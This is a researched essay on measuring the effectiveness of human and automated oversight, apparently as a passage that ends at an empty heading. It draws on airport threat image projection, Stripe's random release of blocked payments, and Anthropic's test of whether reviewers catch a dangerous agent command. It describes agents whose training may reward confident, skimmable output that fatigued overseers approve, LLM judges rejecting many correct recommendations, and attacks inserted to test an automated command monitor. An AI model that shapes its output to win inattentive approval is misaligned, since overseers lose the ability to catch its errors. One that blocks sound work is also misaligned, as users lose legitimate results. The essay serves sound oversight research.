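Such speed suggests reflexive vetoes, but it doesn't show that the vetoes were wrong. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the system, said that it identified claims the company had a right to deny. If he is right, the people who wrote the list deserve the credit, because the doctors who signed the denials added nothing to its accuracy. Patients sued over the denials, and Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reported that a federal judge allowed part of the lawsuit to proceed. A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) filed that August left two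 named plaintiffs.

A slow decision does not show that the overseer read the file, because they may have opened it and then taken a phone call. Some fast decisions are well informed, since a developer who has followed an agent's work may need only a second to recognise that a short command is safe. The shortest plausible review time therefore depends on how much the overseer has to read and how much they already know.

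Employers who reward speed may discourage the reading that makes oversight useful. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes a monthly dashboard that listed four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance. Cigna said this was the average time its doctors took, while Debby Day, one of the doctors, said it was the maximum they were supposed to take. Day worked more slowly than most colleagues and reported finding errors in files that nurses had prepared. In one, the nurse had entered a mother's name instead of her newborn's, a mistake that Day said would certainly have led to a denial.

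Cigna told Day to raise her productivity score or risk dismissal. Rucker and Armstrong could reproduce most doctors' scores by multiplying the number of cases by the time allotted for each and dividing by the hours worked. A doctor who read nothing could get an excellent score under this formula. Day complained that the company did not measure the quality of decisions. Cigna called Day a disgruntled former employee, disputed the reporters' account of the score and said it did not tie doctors' pay to denials or to the time they spent on cases.

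Time pressure probably favours whichever answer takes less work. Cigna argued that a doctor in a hurry would approve claims, since denials require a deeper review. A former Cigna doctor said that denials were quicker because nurses had already drafted the wording. For someone using a coding agent, approval is usually quicker because the work can then continue.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems but sets no measure of how well the overseers must perform. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on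 a machine's output.

For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This is the article's most specific requirement, but it does not set how accurate the reviewers must be. The article sets no minimum catch rate, maximum wrong-veto rate or minimum review time.

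The article does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed high-risk uses, such as remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws.

Technical standards or official guidelines could still introduce a measure. The law presumes that systems conforming to the relevant European standards meet its requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated briefing on the law's timetable, reports that standards bodies had published only one of these standards, on quality management, as of October 2026. The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying Article 14.

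*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily assess whether oversight is effective. An inspector can check that a stop button works, but whether someone will press it at the right moment also depends on their training, workload and alertness.

### How agents may wear down their overseers

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing AI agents makes people worse at it over time. Agents produce plans, commands and explanations faster than users can review them, often while users are trying to finish their own work. After many requests, users stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also develop shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do exactly what its plan describes or that code is correct because it passed its tests.

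Over time, people who delegate a task to an agent get less practice at it and may lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "irony of automation", which observed that automation erodes the skills operators need when it fails.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may treat a user's approval as evidence that the agent did well and use it to train the next version. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training may produce agents whose output sounds more confident and is easier to skim. Approval rates could then rise even if the agents had become no safer.

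The evidence is stronger for short-term fatigue than for the rest of the argument. In Anthropic's experiment, the 1,053 paid testers were less likely to block a dangerous command after seeing many prompts. The evidence for lasting loss of skill comes largely from other kinds of automation, users' own accounts, and studies of people using AI for tasks such as writing essays. Mitchell and colleagues present the feedback loop as a risk but do not show that it has occurred.

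They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to assess, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must authorise partway through a long plan. This shows that overseeing an agent is harder, but not that people cannot learn to do it. Researchers could test whether people learn by following the same overseers for months and regularly measuring their sensitivity.

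Better explanations and logs might also help. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that users seldom study every detail and that explanations can increase unwarranted trust. From fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) found in *The Oversight Fallacy* that to oversee an agent effectively, users must know what it can do, see what it is doing, be able to control it and have time to intervene.

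Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for changes in approvals and review times to detect declining attention. Two warning signs are that reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and that an overseer disagrees with the agent less often as the work continues. Both could have harmless causes, since the overseer may have learned to recognise routine requests or the agent may have improved. It is more worrying if an overseer spends no longer on complex actions than on simple ones, or stops asking for information when the stakes rise, because experience and a better agent explain these patterns less easily.

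Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers might use the data to evaluate performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. An overseer who knows that the software flags quick approvals can wait before clicking. Review times are therefore likely to be more reliable when employers use them to decide who needs a break rather than who deserves a bonus.

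## Planted test cases

A planted test case is a made-up proposal that an employer puts among the real ones to see how the overseer treats it. The employer already knows whether the proposal is harmful, so a veto is evidence about the overseer's judgment even though the blocked action never happens.

The employer has to make sure that approving a harmful test case does no damage. Airports add a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, and software can display a dangerous command that it will not run. If the test case replaces a real proposal, the overseer must then see the real one so that it still gets reviewed.

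Planted cases also make testing faster when harm is rare. It can take some 30,000 real proposals to expose an overseer who approves everything, but five planted harmful cases are enough, because an overseer who catches 75% of harmful proposals would miss all five only about once in a thousand times.

### Weapons projected into luggage

Airport security screeners look for weapons in X-ray images of luggage. Real bombs and guns are extremely rare, so many airports use threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a prohibited item to between 1% and 4% of the bags on screen. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately reveals whether it had added an item. If it had, the screener examines the bag again without the item; otherwise, staff search the bag or test it for traces of explosives. The European Union requires extra training for screeners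 whose catch rate on these images falls below a set level, and some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed four years of tests at a European airport, covering 1,199,838 test images and 728 screeners. They asked whether the catch rates were reliable, meaning that a second measurement would give similar results, and valid, meaning that they reflected how well screeners found real prohibited items.

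Reliability is the share of the variation in scores, from 0 to 1, that comes from real differences between people. The rest comes from chance, such as one screener getting easier images than another. To estimate reliability, Buser and colleagues randomly split each screener's results into two halves and checked how closely the two catch rates agreed across all screeners. They repeated this 10,000 times and averaged the results.

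Longer tests are more reliable because lucky and unlucky images even out. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts by how much:

r₂ = k × r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

Here r₁ is the reliability of the original test, r₂ is the reliability of the new test, and k is how many times longer the new test is. In the first six months of the data, 93 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7. Doubling that to 186 images (k = 2) raises the reliability to 1.4 / 1.7, or about 0.82. A reliability of 0.9 takes nearly four times as many images as 0.7, and Buser and colleagues put the number at 357. They found that the formula matched the reliabilities they measured at different test lengths.

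About 100 images were enough for a reliability of 0.7 as long as the average catch rate stayed below 90%. Psychologists often treat 0.7 as the minimum for rough comparisons, but recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score can affect someone's job. As the airport's catch rates rose, more screeners scored close to the maximum, which made them harder to tell apart. In the last six months, a reliability of 0.7 required 189 images. Reaching 0.9 would have required 728, which is more than any screener saw in that time.

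Few other workplaces could run as many tests as the airport. It added test images to about 2.9% of bags, so it needed roughly 3,400 bags to show 100 of them. An overseer who reviews 20 proposals a day, 3% of them planted, would need about eight months to see 100 planted cases. Even then, an overseer with a true catch rate of 80% could easily score between 72% and 88% by chance.

To check whether screeners' results on projected images predict how well they detect real items, Buser and colleagues used covert tests, in which people recruited by the airport try to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners at the X-ray machines caught 79% of the items in about 1,200 tests. A screener one standard deviation above average on projected images had nearly 1.5 times the odds of catching a real item, which would raise a catch rate of 79% to about 85%. The analysis controlled for the type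 of item, the checkpoint, the machine and the difficulty of the test.

In a study at one airport, screeners caught a larger share of the projected items than of the real ones. A screener who scores 90% on projected images therefore would not necessarily catch 90% of real weapons, but is probably better than one who scores 75%. Earlier research by Mitroff and colleagues found a moderate link between scores on projected images and on covert tests in one dataset and no link in another.

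### Estimating prevented harms

A catch rate from planted cases can help estimate how many harms an overseer prevented. Suppose the overseer catches a share h of harmful proposals, and M missed harms come to light. The missed harms are then a share 1 − h of all the harmful proposals, so there were about M / (1 − h) of them, and the overseer blocked a share h of that number:

prevented harms ≈ M × h / (1 − h)

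The skilled overseer in the five-overseer example missed 5 harms. If the overseer catches 75% of planted cases, the estimate is 5 × 0.75 / 0.25, or 15 prevented harms, which is correct. The overseer's ordinary record alone was compatible with any number from 0 to 50.

The estimate is sensitive to errors in the catch rate. With 100 planted cases, a measured rate of 75% could reflect a true rate between about 66% and 84%, which would put the estimate between about 10 and 25 prevented harms. The number of missed harms also varies by chance, and some may never come to light. When harm is so rare that no missed harms have occurred, the formula gives zero for any catch rate below 100%, so it is of little use for judging a short period of work. The formula also assumes that the overseer catches real harms as often as planted ones.

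### A dangerous command among the prompts

Anthropic used planted cases to test how well people review an AI agent's commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the dangerous command did no harm.

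Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Claude Code's automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only 6 that it had allowed. If each command had needed approval from both, and neither had behaved differently as a result, 943 would have been blocked. Human review would have added about 0.6 percentage points to the automated check's catch rate.

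Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This is consistent with repeated approvals dulling attention. But Anthropic does not report whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it did not, the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through fastest from the start.

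The experiment provides much more information about the group than about any one tester. Chance would move the group's result by only about two percentage points in either direction. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so a refusal could have come from a consistently careful tester or from a careless one who happened to be paying attention.

The result may not apply to developers working on their own projects. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where they had no data of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing could go wrong there. But knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Players of the browser game about approving an agent's commands missed only about one threat in three, but they presumably expected threats.

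Anthropic has a commercial interest in the automated check. That is no reason to doubt the counts, but the result would be more convincing if outside researchers repeated the test with commands they chose and with developers working on real projects.

The most important missing figure is how often the testers refused harmless prompts. If they refused 3%, which is the overall refusal rate among Claude Code's users in production, their d′ was about 0.8, so they had some ability to recognise danger. If they refused 13.6%, their d′ was zero, so they did no better than refusing at random.

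The automated check's 89% is also hard to interpret without knowing how many harmless commands the check blocks. The result would be excellent if it blocked 1% of them, but worthless if it blocked 89%. At Gusto, a software company that uses the check, about 10% of sessions included at least one block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the check works "without slowing legitimate tasks", but the figure does not measure how many of the blocked actions were harmful.

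### Why a test needs harmless cases

Some AI overseers block almost everything, which earns a near-perfect score on a test that contains only harmful cases. *Beyond Accuracy* had five language models judge restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the user's requirements. The models rejected at least 99% of the flawed recommendations, but also 39% of the correct ones. When a recommendation came with a detailed account of how an assistant had checked it, they rejected 60% of the correct ones, and one model rejected nearly all of them.

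These rates come from trials in which the models could not tell which restaurant each customer review described. Labelling the reviews reduced the wrong rejections considerably but did not eliminate them. If the test had included only flawed recommendations, all five models would have scored nearly perfectly.

In 98% of the catches in the study, the model correctly named the requirement that the recommendation had broken. Employers could ask human overseers to explain their vetoes, because someone who blocks everything unread will seldom identify the right problem. They would still need harmless test cases, since the same models also rejected a great deal of sound work.

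An employer may not need to plant harmless cases if real harm is very rare. When only 1 real proposal in 10,000 is harmful, almost every veto of a real proposal is wrong, so the overall veto rate nearly equals the wrong-veto rate. The employer can combine that rate with the catch rate on planted harmful cases to calculate d′.

This shortcut fails when overseers also block things for other reasons. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, the system counted how many ordinary bags the screeners rejected. Many of those bags broke rules on liquids or electronics, so the researchers could not calculate a wrong-veto rate. Some checked-luggage systems show stored images of entire bags, which lets an airport include bags it knows are harmless.

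Harmless test cases should look about as suspicious as harmful ones. If every harmful case involves deleting something and every harmless case only lists files, an overseer can get a perfect score by blocking all deletions. A harder pair, based on the Terraform accident, would use the same clean-up command on a correctly configured laptop and on a misconfigured one. An overseer who approves the command only on the correctly configured laptop has either checked the configuration or guessed correctly.

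### Doctors working with a failing AI

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants to classify recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. The system gave both correct and incorrect recommendations. They describe the participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students.

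The researchers told participants that the AI had achieved 96% accuracy in earlier tests, but they had edited its recommendations so that its accuracy fell over four blocks of ten recordings, from 90% in the first block to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. Half the recordings in each block were normal. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

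Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Half of them had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's recommendation, and the accuracy of these unaided answers did not fall significantly. This suggests that bad advice, rather than tiredness or harder recordings, caused most of the decline. Answering first did not protect participants from the bad advice, as their final answers in the last block were 52% accurate, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first.

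Only six of the 48 participants mentioned the AI's declining reliability without prompting, and 18 did so when the researchers asked about changes in the system.

The results also show how misleading a test can be if every recommendation in it is wrong. Anyone who reversed all the AI's recommendations would have scored 100% in the last block but only 10% in the first. In the first block, when the AI was working well, participants would have scored 90% by accepting every recommendation, but their oversight lowered this to 81%. They must have overridden at least 9% of the correct recommendations in that block, and as many as 21% if they also caught every wrong one.

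In a real clinic, doctors could examine the patient and look at other information, which might help them notice bad advice. But they would have less time, and a real fault might develop more slowly than a planted one and be harder to spot.

### Why people miss rare harms

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search images somewhat like those airport screeners see. Their participants missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007).

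*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that people raise their threshold for reporting a target when targets are rare, with no consistent change in sensitivity. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average. Part of the shift is sensible, because an overseer should need stronger evidence to block a proposal when harm is rarer. A higher miss rate therefore doesn't prove carelessness, although people may raise their thresholds further than the consequences of misses and false alarms justify.

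Haste may explain some of the misses. Fleck and Mitroff asked 20 people to look for tools among other objects. When only 2% of the images contained a tool, participants who could not change their answers missed 31% of the tools. Those who could correct their previous answer missed 10%, which suggests that people often noticed a tool just after pressing the wrong key. A short delay before an approved command runs, with a button to cancel it, might prevent similar mistakes. It would help less with inattention, which Dewis, Hout and colleagues blame for most misses (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, 2026).

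Because of the low-prevalence effect, a test with many harmful cases can exaggerate the share of harms an overseer catches at work. In a test where half the cases are harmful, the skilled overseer from the five-overseer example might become readier to block. If this overseer's d′ stayed at 2.5 and their threshold moved to midway between the two groups, they would catch 89% of the harmful cases, up from 75% at work, and wrongly block 11% of the harmless ones. An employer who wants to measure everyday performance should therefore plant harmful cases sparingly.

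Frequent test cases may help people find real targets. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T among similar shapes. A T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary trials, on which the students received no feedback. The researchers then added 50 test trials and told the students after each one whether it had contained a T. With these added, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials, and false alarms remained rare. In a later experiment that tracked eye movements and used two kinds of target, the share of targets found in ordinary trials rose from 68% to 76%.

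Becker and colleagues also compared test trials with and without feedback. Detection improved both ways, so the main benefit probably came from making targets seem more common. Feedback still appeared to help with the kind of target the researchers planted less often.

Feedback on ordinary cases may have the opposite effect. Caruso and colleagues found larger threshold shifts in studies that gave feedback after every trial. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find, whereas feedback on a planted target reminds people that targets appear.

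It is uncertain how well this would work outside the laboratory. When Becker and colleagues scattered tests among the ordinary trials in their first experiment, one trial in six was a test. Few developers would tolerate a fake dangerous command in every sixth prompt. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that in earlier research, bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased false alarms as well as detections. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

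### Tests that overseers recognise

Overseers who recognise a test can pass it without reviewing real cases carefully. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked screeners to rate a representative sample of projected images. About a third looked unrealistic, according to Buser and colleagues' summary.

Suppose an overseer recognises a third of the tests, blocks all of those and catches 70% of the others. They would score 80%, ten points higher than their catch rate on tests that look real. An overseer who blocks only the tests they recognise would score 33% and prevent no harm.

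Repeated images may also become familiar. The airport in Buser and colleagues' study stored about 1,000 images for each of its two types of X-ray machine and replaced at least 10% of them every year. Catch rates rose over the four years, but the data cannot show whether screeners became better at finding weapons or learned to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues suggest replacing more of the easy images when the average catch rate approaches 90%.

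A fake command from a coding agent may stand out because it has nothing to do with the task. A developer building a web page might refuse a command to delete a database just because it seems out of place. Real accidents can be harder to spot because they arise from the task, as the Terraform clean-up did. More realistic tests would alter a command that the agent had a reason to run, for example by pointing a routine deletion at the wrong folder.

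Covert tests are harder to recognise because they use real objects, and can also test manual searches and pat-downs. But they take more work, so airports run fewer of them. The screeners in Buser and colleagues' comparison averaged about 2.5 covert tests each and more than 1,000 projected images. Two or three tests are far too few to rate an individual, but the pooled results could show whether scores on the projected images reflected how well screeners detected real objects.

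Immediate feedback on projected images can also mislead screeners. When the system reports that it did not add an item, a screener may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. Buser and colleagues recommend keeping covert tests partly because they remind screeners that a suspicious shape may be a real weapon.

### Harms that nobody planted

A catch rate from planted cases depends on which harms the employer chose to plant. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, about 600 of the 1,000 images for each type of machine showed explosives. In the covert tests, screeners' odds of finding a knife were about half their odds of finding a gun, and their odds of passing the hardest tests were about an eighth of their odds of passing the easiest. The airport could therefore change its screeners' average score by changing the mix of items, even if their abilities stayed the same.

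Practice with one kind of target may not help with another. In Becker and colleagues' second experiment, students looked for both Ts and Os. When all the test trials contained the same letter, they became better at finding that letter in the ordinary trials but no better at finding the other. Eye tracking in the next experiment showed that students tended to look first at shapes resembling the letter that appeared more often in the tests. Training on several kinds of weapon might help people find weapons in general, but these experiments used simple shapes and did not test this.

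Very rare kinds of target are especially easy to miss, even when targets in general are less rare. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) used data from a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 27% of the items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, compared with 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time. An employer who keeps planting the same few dangerous commands may get a high catch rate for those commands and learn little about how well overseers catch others.

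The estimate of prevented harms can be far off if the overseer catches planted kinds of harm at a different rate from other kinds. Suppose an overseer catches 90% of the kinds of harm that the employer plants and 30% of all other kinds. If half of the real harmful proposals are of other kinds, the true catch rate is 60%. Based on the planted cases, the employer would estimate that the overseer prevents nine harms for each one missed, when the true figure is 1.5.

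Employers can broaden their tests by drawing on past accidents and near-misses, and by asking outsiders to write some of the cases. Anthropic had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, test its automated check by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic and, after Anthropic had improved the check, tested it again with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The improved check caught about half of the attacks that the old version missed, though it missed about 2% of those that the old version caught. The improvement therefore extended beyond the examples Anthropic had studied. But Apollo wrote both sets of attacks, so the result cannot show how the check would handle an attack that Apollo had not thought of.

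## Letting some blocked cases through at random

Planted cases show how an overseer treats harms that somebody thought to invent. To learn about the real actions an overseer blocked, an organisation can use random release, allowing a randomly chosen share of those actions and observing the outcomes directly. Some of the released actions will do real harm.

### Counting the frauds a payment company stopped

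Stripe processes online payments for hundreds of thousands of businesses. Its software gives each payment a risk score and can block those with high scores. If a thief's payment gets through, the cardholder may dispute the charge. Stripe then learns that the payment was fraudulent, and the business that made the sale loses the money. A blocked payment never leads to a dispute, so Stripe can't tell whether it stopped a thief or a genuine customer.

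In his 2018 talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Michael Manapat explained how Stripe deals with this. In the simplest version, the software would normally block every payment that scores above 50, but it lets a random 5% of them through. Manapat illustrated this with invented figures for a million payments.

| | Payments | Fraudulent | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low score, all allowed | 900,000 | 10,000 | 890,000 |
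| High score, released at random | 5,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| High score, estimated total | 100,000 | 80,000 | 20,000 |

Stripe released one high-scoring payment in 20, so each released payment stands for 20. Multiplying the middle row by 20 gives the bottom row. Precision, the share of vetoes that stopped something harmful, and the catch rate follow from it:

precision = 80,000 / 100,000 = 80%

catch rate = 80,000 / (80,000 + 10,000) = 89%

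These figures are for a policy of blocking every high-scoring payment. Because 5% went through, the software actually stopped about 76,000 frauds and let 4,000 happen to measure the rest.

The 20,000 blocked legitimate payments are false declines, the payment industry's name for wrong vetoes. They make up 2.2% of the 910,000 legitimate payments. Combined with the catch rate, that gives a d′ of about 3.2. Without random release, a company hears about false declines mainly from customers who complain. Manapat describes a business that reports such complaints and asks what would happen if Stripe blocked only payments scoring above 70. Stripe couldn't answer if it had never seen the outcome of a payment that scored above 50.

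The same calculation works when a person makes the decisions. After the overseer records a veto, a computer randomly decides whether the action goes ahead. If overseers chose which of their vetoes to release, they would probably pick the ones they doubted most, and those cases would not represent the rest.

### Inverse-probability weighting

Multiplying by 20 is an example of inverse-probability weighting, in which each observed case counts as 1 divided by its probability of being observed. Manapat compares it to guessing how many times someone tossed a fair coin if it came up heads ten times. The best guess is 20 tosses, because each toss had a one-in-two chance of landing heads.

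The release probability can vary from case to case. Manapat recommends releasing many payments that score 51, fewer that score 60 or 80, and perhaps one in 1,000 or 10,000 of those that score 100. A payment that scores 100 is almost certainly fraudulent, so releasing it costs money and reveals little. Releasing a borderline case adds almost nothing to the expected loss, because at the best threshold, blocking an action and allowing it have the same expected loss.

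Another small example from the talk shows how the weights work when the probabilities differ. Stripe saw the outcomes of four payments:

| Score | Chance of being allowed | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 1 | Legitimate |
| 45 | 100% | 1 | Fraudulent |
| Between 50 and 62 | 25% | 4 | Legitimate |
| 65 | 20% | 5 | Fraudulent |

If Stripe blocks payments that score above 50, the blocked payments have a total weight of 9. Fraudulent payments make up 5 of that, so precision is 56%. The catch rate is 83%, because the policy stops 5 of the total fraud weight of 6. If Stripe blocks only payments that score above 62, precision rises to 100% and the catch rate stays at 83%. Four payments are far too few for a real decision, but with millions a company can test many policies on the same data.

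### Why low release rates give noisy estimates

The accuracy of the estimate depends mainly on how many cases the organisation releases. With 5,000 releases, the 80% precision figure would have a margin of error of only about one percentage point either way. If Stripe released only 50 payments, the margin would be about 11 points, and the estimate of frauds stopped could easily fall between 69,000 and 91,000.

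Few human overseers veto enough actions for random release to give a usable estimate of the harms they prevented. The skilled overseer in the five-overseer example blocked 50 actions, 15 of them harmful. If the employer gave each blocked action a 5% chance of release, the estimate of prevented harms could only be a multiple of 20. About 46% of the time, none of the 15 harmful actions would be released and the estimate would be 0. Pooling the vetoes of many overseers would give a usable estimate for the group, but not for any one overseer.

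Very unequal release rates add to the noise. If Stripe releases one in 10,000 of the payments that score 100, each released fraud counts as 10,000 frauds. In the million-payment example, one such fraud could raise the estimate of frauds stopped from 80,000 to 90,000. When Stripe first tracked its precision and catch rate over a moving 90-day window, the figures jumped whenever a payment with such a large weight entered or left the window.

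Manapat suggests measuring the uncertainty by bootstrapping. An analyst draws payments at random from the log, putting each one back before drawing the next, until the new sample is as large as the log, then recalculates precision and catch rate. Repeating the whole process about 1,000 times shows how much the results vary. The method can understate the uncertainty if the log contains none of the rare payments with very large weights.

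The weights also assume that cases are independent, but a thief whose card fails may try it ten times in a row. Manapat therefore suggests choosing at random, once per checkout session, whether to allow or block every attempt in it. An AI agent may also try another command for the same purpose after a refusal, so an employer might need to make one random choice per task.

### Frauds that nobody reports in time

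Releasing a payment reveals its outcome only if someone reports the fraud. *Causal Label Recovery in Payment Networks* (Dhama, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 fraudulent card payments. The network declines 4,000 of them. Of the 6,000 it approves, 2,000 are never reported, because the cardholder doesn't notice or the bank absorbs a small loss. Another 1,500 are reported too late to use, and about 200 of the remaining 2,500 carry the wrong label. That leaves the network with correct labels for about 2,300 of the 10,000 frauds.

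In this illustration, only 5 in 12 approved frauds lead to a report in time. If the same were true in the Stripe example, the company would see about 1,667 frauds among the 5,000 released payments instead of 4,000. It would conclude that only 33% of its vetoes were right and that it had turned away nearly 67,000 good customers, when the true figures were 80% and 20,000. Unreported harm therefore makes an overseer look overcautious. The catch rate would still be 89%, because the same share of frauds would go unreported among the low-scoring payments.

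Dhama corrects for this by dividing by the probability of each step. With a 5% chance of release and a 5-in-12 chance of a timely report, each reported fraud counts as 48 frauds rather than 20. The company chose the release probability but has to estimate the reporting probability, and the answer will be wrong if, for example, banks report large frauds more often and the estimate ignores this. The labels may also be wrong, since some cardholders forget a purchase and dispute it.

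Waiting longer reduces the number of missing reports, and Manapat allows 60 days for disputes to arrive. *Delay Complexity Dimension* (2026), a theoretical work on learning from late labels, treats the delay as information, because the longer an event goes without happening, the less likely it is to happen at all. Suppose 80% of released payments are fraudulent and cardholders dispute 90% of the frauds within 60 days. A released payment still undisputed by then has a 29% chance of being fraudulent, so counting it as legitimate would often be a mistake.

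Fraud may have changed by the time the reports arrive. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that random audits of past cases cannot guarantee the current error rate unless someone assumes a limit on how fast fraud changes. Deng compares two hypothetical worlds with identical evidence so far. The software's next decisions are all right in one and all wrong in the other, but a manager who has only past evidence would act the same way in both.

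Deng proposes deciding how much of a monthly rise in the error rate to allow for before looking at the audit results. If the allowance is 0.1 percentage points a month and audit results that are three months old on average show an error rate of at most 0.4%, the manager should plan for a rate of up to 0.7%. In simulated audits of three public datasets, Deng found that auditing too few cases delayed the point at which software could take over decisions, while auditing too many eventually increased the staff's workload.

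### Guessing the outcome instead

Many organisations never release blocked cases and guess how they would have turned out. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, trained a fraud model for eBay on 2.06 million approved payments with known outcomes and 3.91 million blocked payments with unknown outcomes. For the blocked payments, a language model wrote a rule that rewarded the fraud model for agreeing with eBay's latest risk score. At a setting that caught 80% of fraud by value, the fraud model's precision by value was 55%, compared with 50% for a model trained only on approved payments.

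The improvement doesn't show that the guesses were right, because payments that eBay blocked never received a fraud label, so the test could not count them. Qu and colleagues warn against treating the guesses as true outcomes. If the latest risk score overstates the risk for some group of customers, a model trained this way may learn to overstate it too.

A lender that accepted some applicants at random provides a better test of such guesses. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, which made small loans in Spain between 2013 and 2019. Monedo granted 1,967 loans without first scoring the applicants. Borrowers fell at least three months behind on 66% of these loans, compared with 39% of the loans granted after scoring.

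These figures also allow a rough estimate of how many refusals were mistaken. Monedo normally accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. If 39% of loans to the people it would normally have accepted went bad, then 73% to 84% of loans to the people it would have refused must have gone bad to bring the total to 66%. On that assumption, roughly a sixth to a quarter of Monedo's refusals turned away someone who would have repaid. The true share could be different, since the random group may have differed from Monedo's usual applicants.

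Kozodoi and colleagues used the random group to compare several ways of guessing what would have happened to rejected applicants. The worst way to train a new scoring model was to assume that all of them would have defaulted, which is the same mistake an employer makes by assuming that every veto was right. When the resulting model picked the safest 20% to 40% of applicants, 31% of them defaulted, compared with 24% for a model that ignored rejected applicants. The best method, which Kozodoi and colleagues designed, labelled only some of the rejected applicants and reduced the figure to 22%.

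Guessing the outcomes of rejected applicants was more useful for predicting how well a model would perform. Predictions based only on accepted applicants typically missed the true share of bad loans by 3.6 percentage points. Kozodoi and colleagues reduced the error to 1.3 points by randomly drawing an outcome for each rejected applicant, with the odds taken from an existing credit score, and averaging over many draws. Inverse-probability weighting reduced it only to 3.2 points. Unlike Stripe, Monedo had not set the probabilities of acceptance itself, so the researchers had to estimate them from the applicants' details.

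A more elaborate method, which combined weighting with predicted outcomes, was off by 11.7 points. Without the random group, the lender could not have reliably discovered that this method was worse than ignoring rejected applicants. An organisation that can't keep releasing cases at random might therefore release one batch and use it to choose a method for estimating how blocked cases would have turned out.

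### Choosing which claims to investigate

Insurers face a related problem because they learn whether a claim is fraudulent only if they investigate it. They usually investigate the claims a model rates most suspicious. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, found in simulations that this practice can leave the model permanently wrong.

In the main simulation, each claim had two characteristics with values between 0 and 1. Each characteristic had a weight that determined how much it raised the chance of fraud. The true weights were both 1, but the model's initial estimates were 2 and 1. The insurer always investigated the claim with the highest predicted chance of fraud, where both characteristics equalled 1. That claim's chance of fraud depended only on the sum of the weights, so after 1,000 investigations the model still could not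 distinguish weights of 1 and 1 from any other pair that added up to 2.

When the insurer instead chose claims at random, with each claim's chance of selection proportional to its predicted chance of fraud, the model learned the correct weights. Revelas and colleagues have not proved that this always works, and in the simulation the model had the right mathematical form.

Randomising investigations is much less risky than randomly releasing blocked actions. The insurer uses some investigators' time on less suspicious claims and may miss some frauds, but it doesn't have to allow anything it would otherwise have stopped. A manager who checks some of an overseer's decisions could likewise choose some of them at random, because checking only the most suspicious approvals would reveal little about harmful actions that look routine.

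### Who bears the loss

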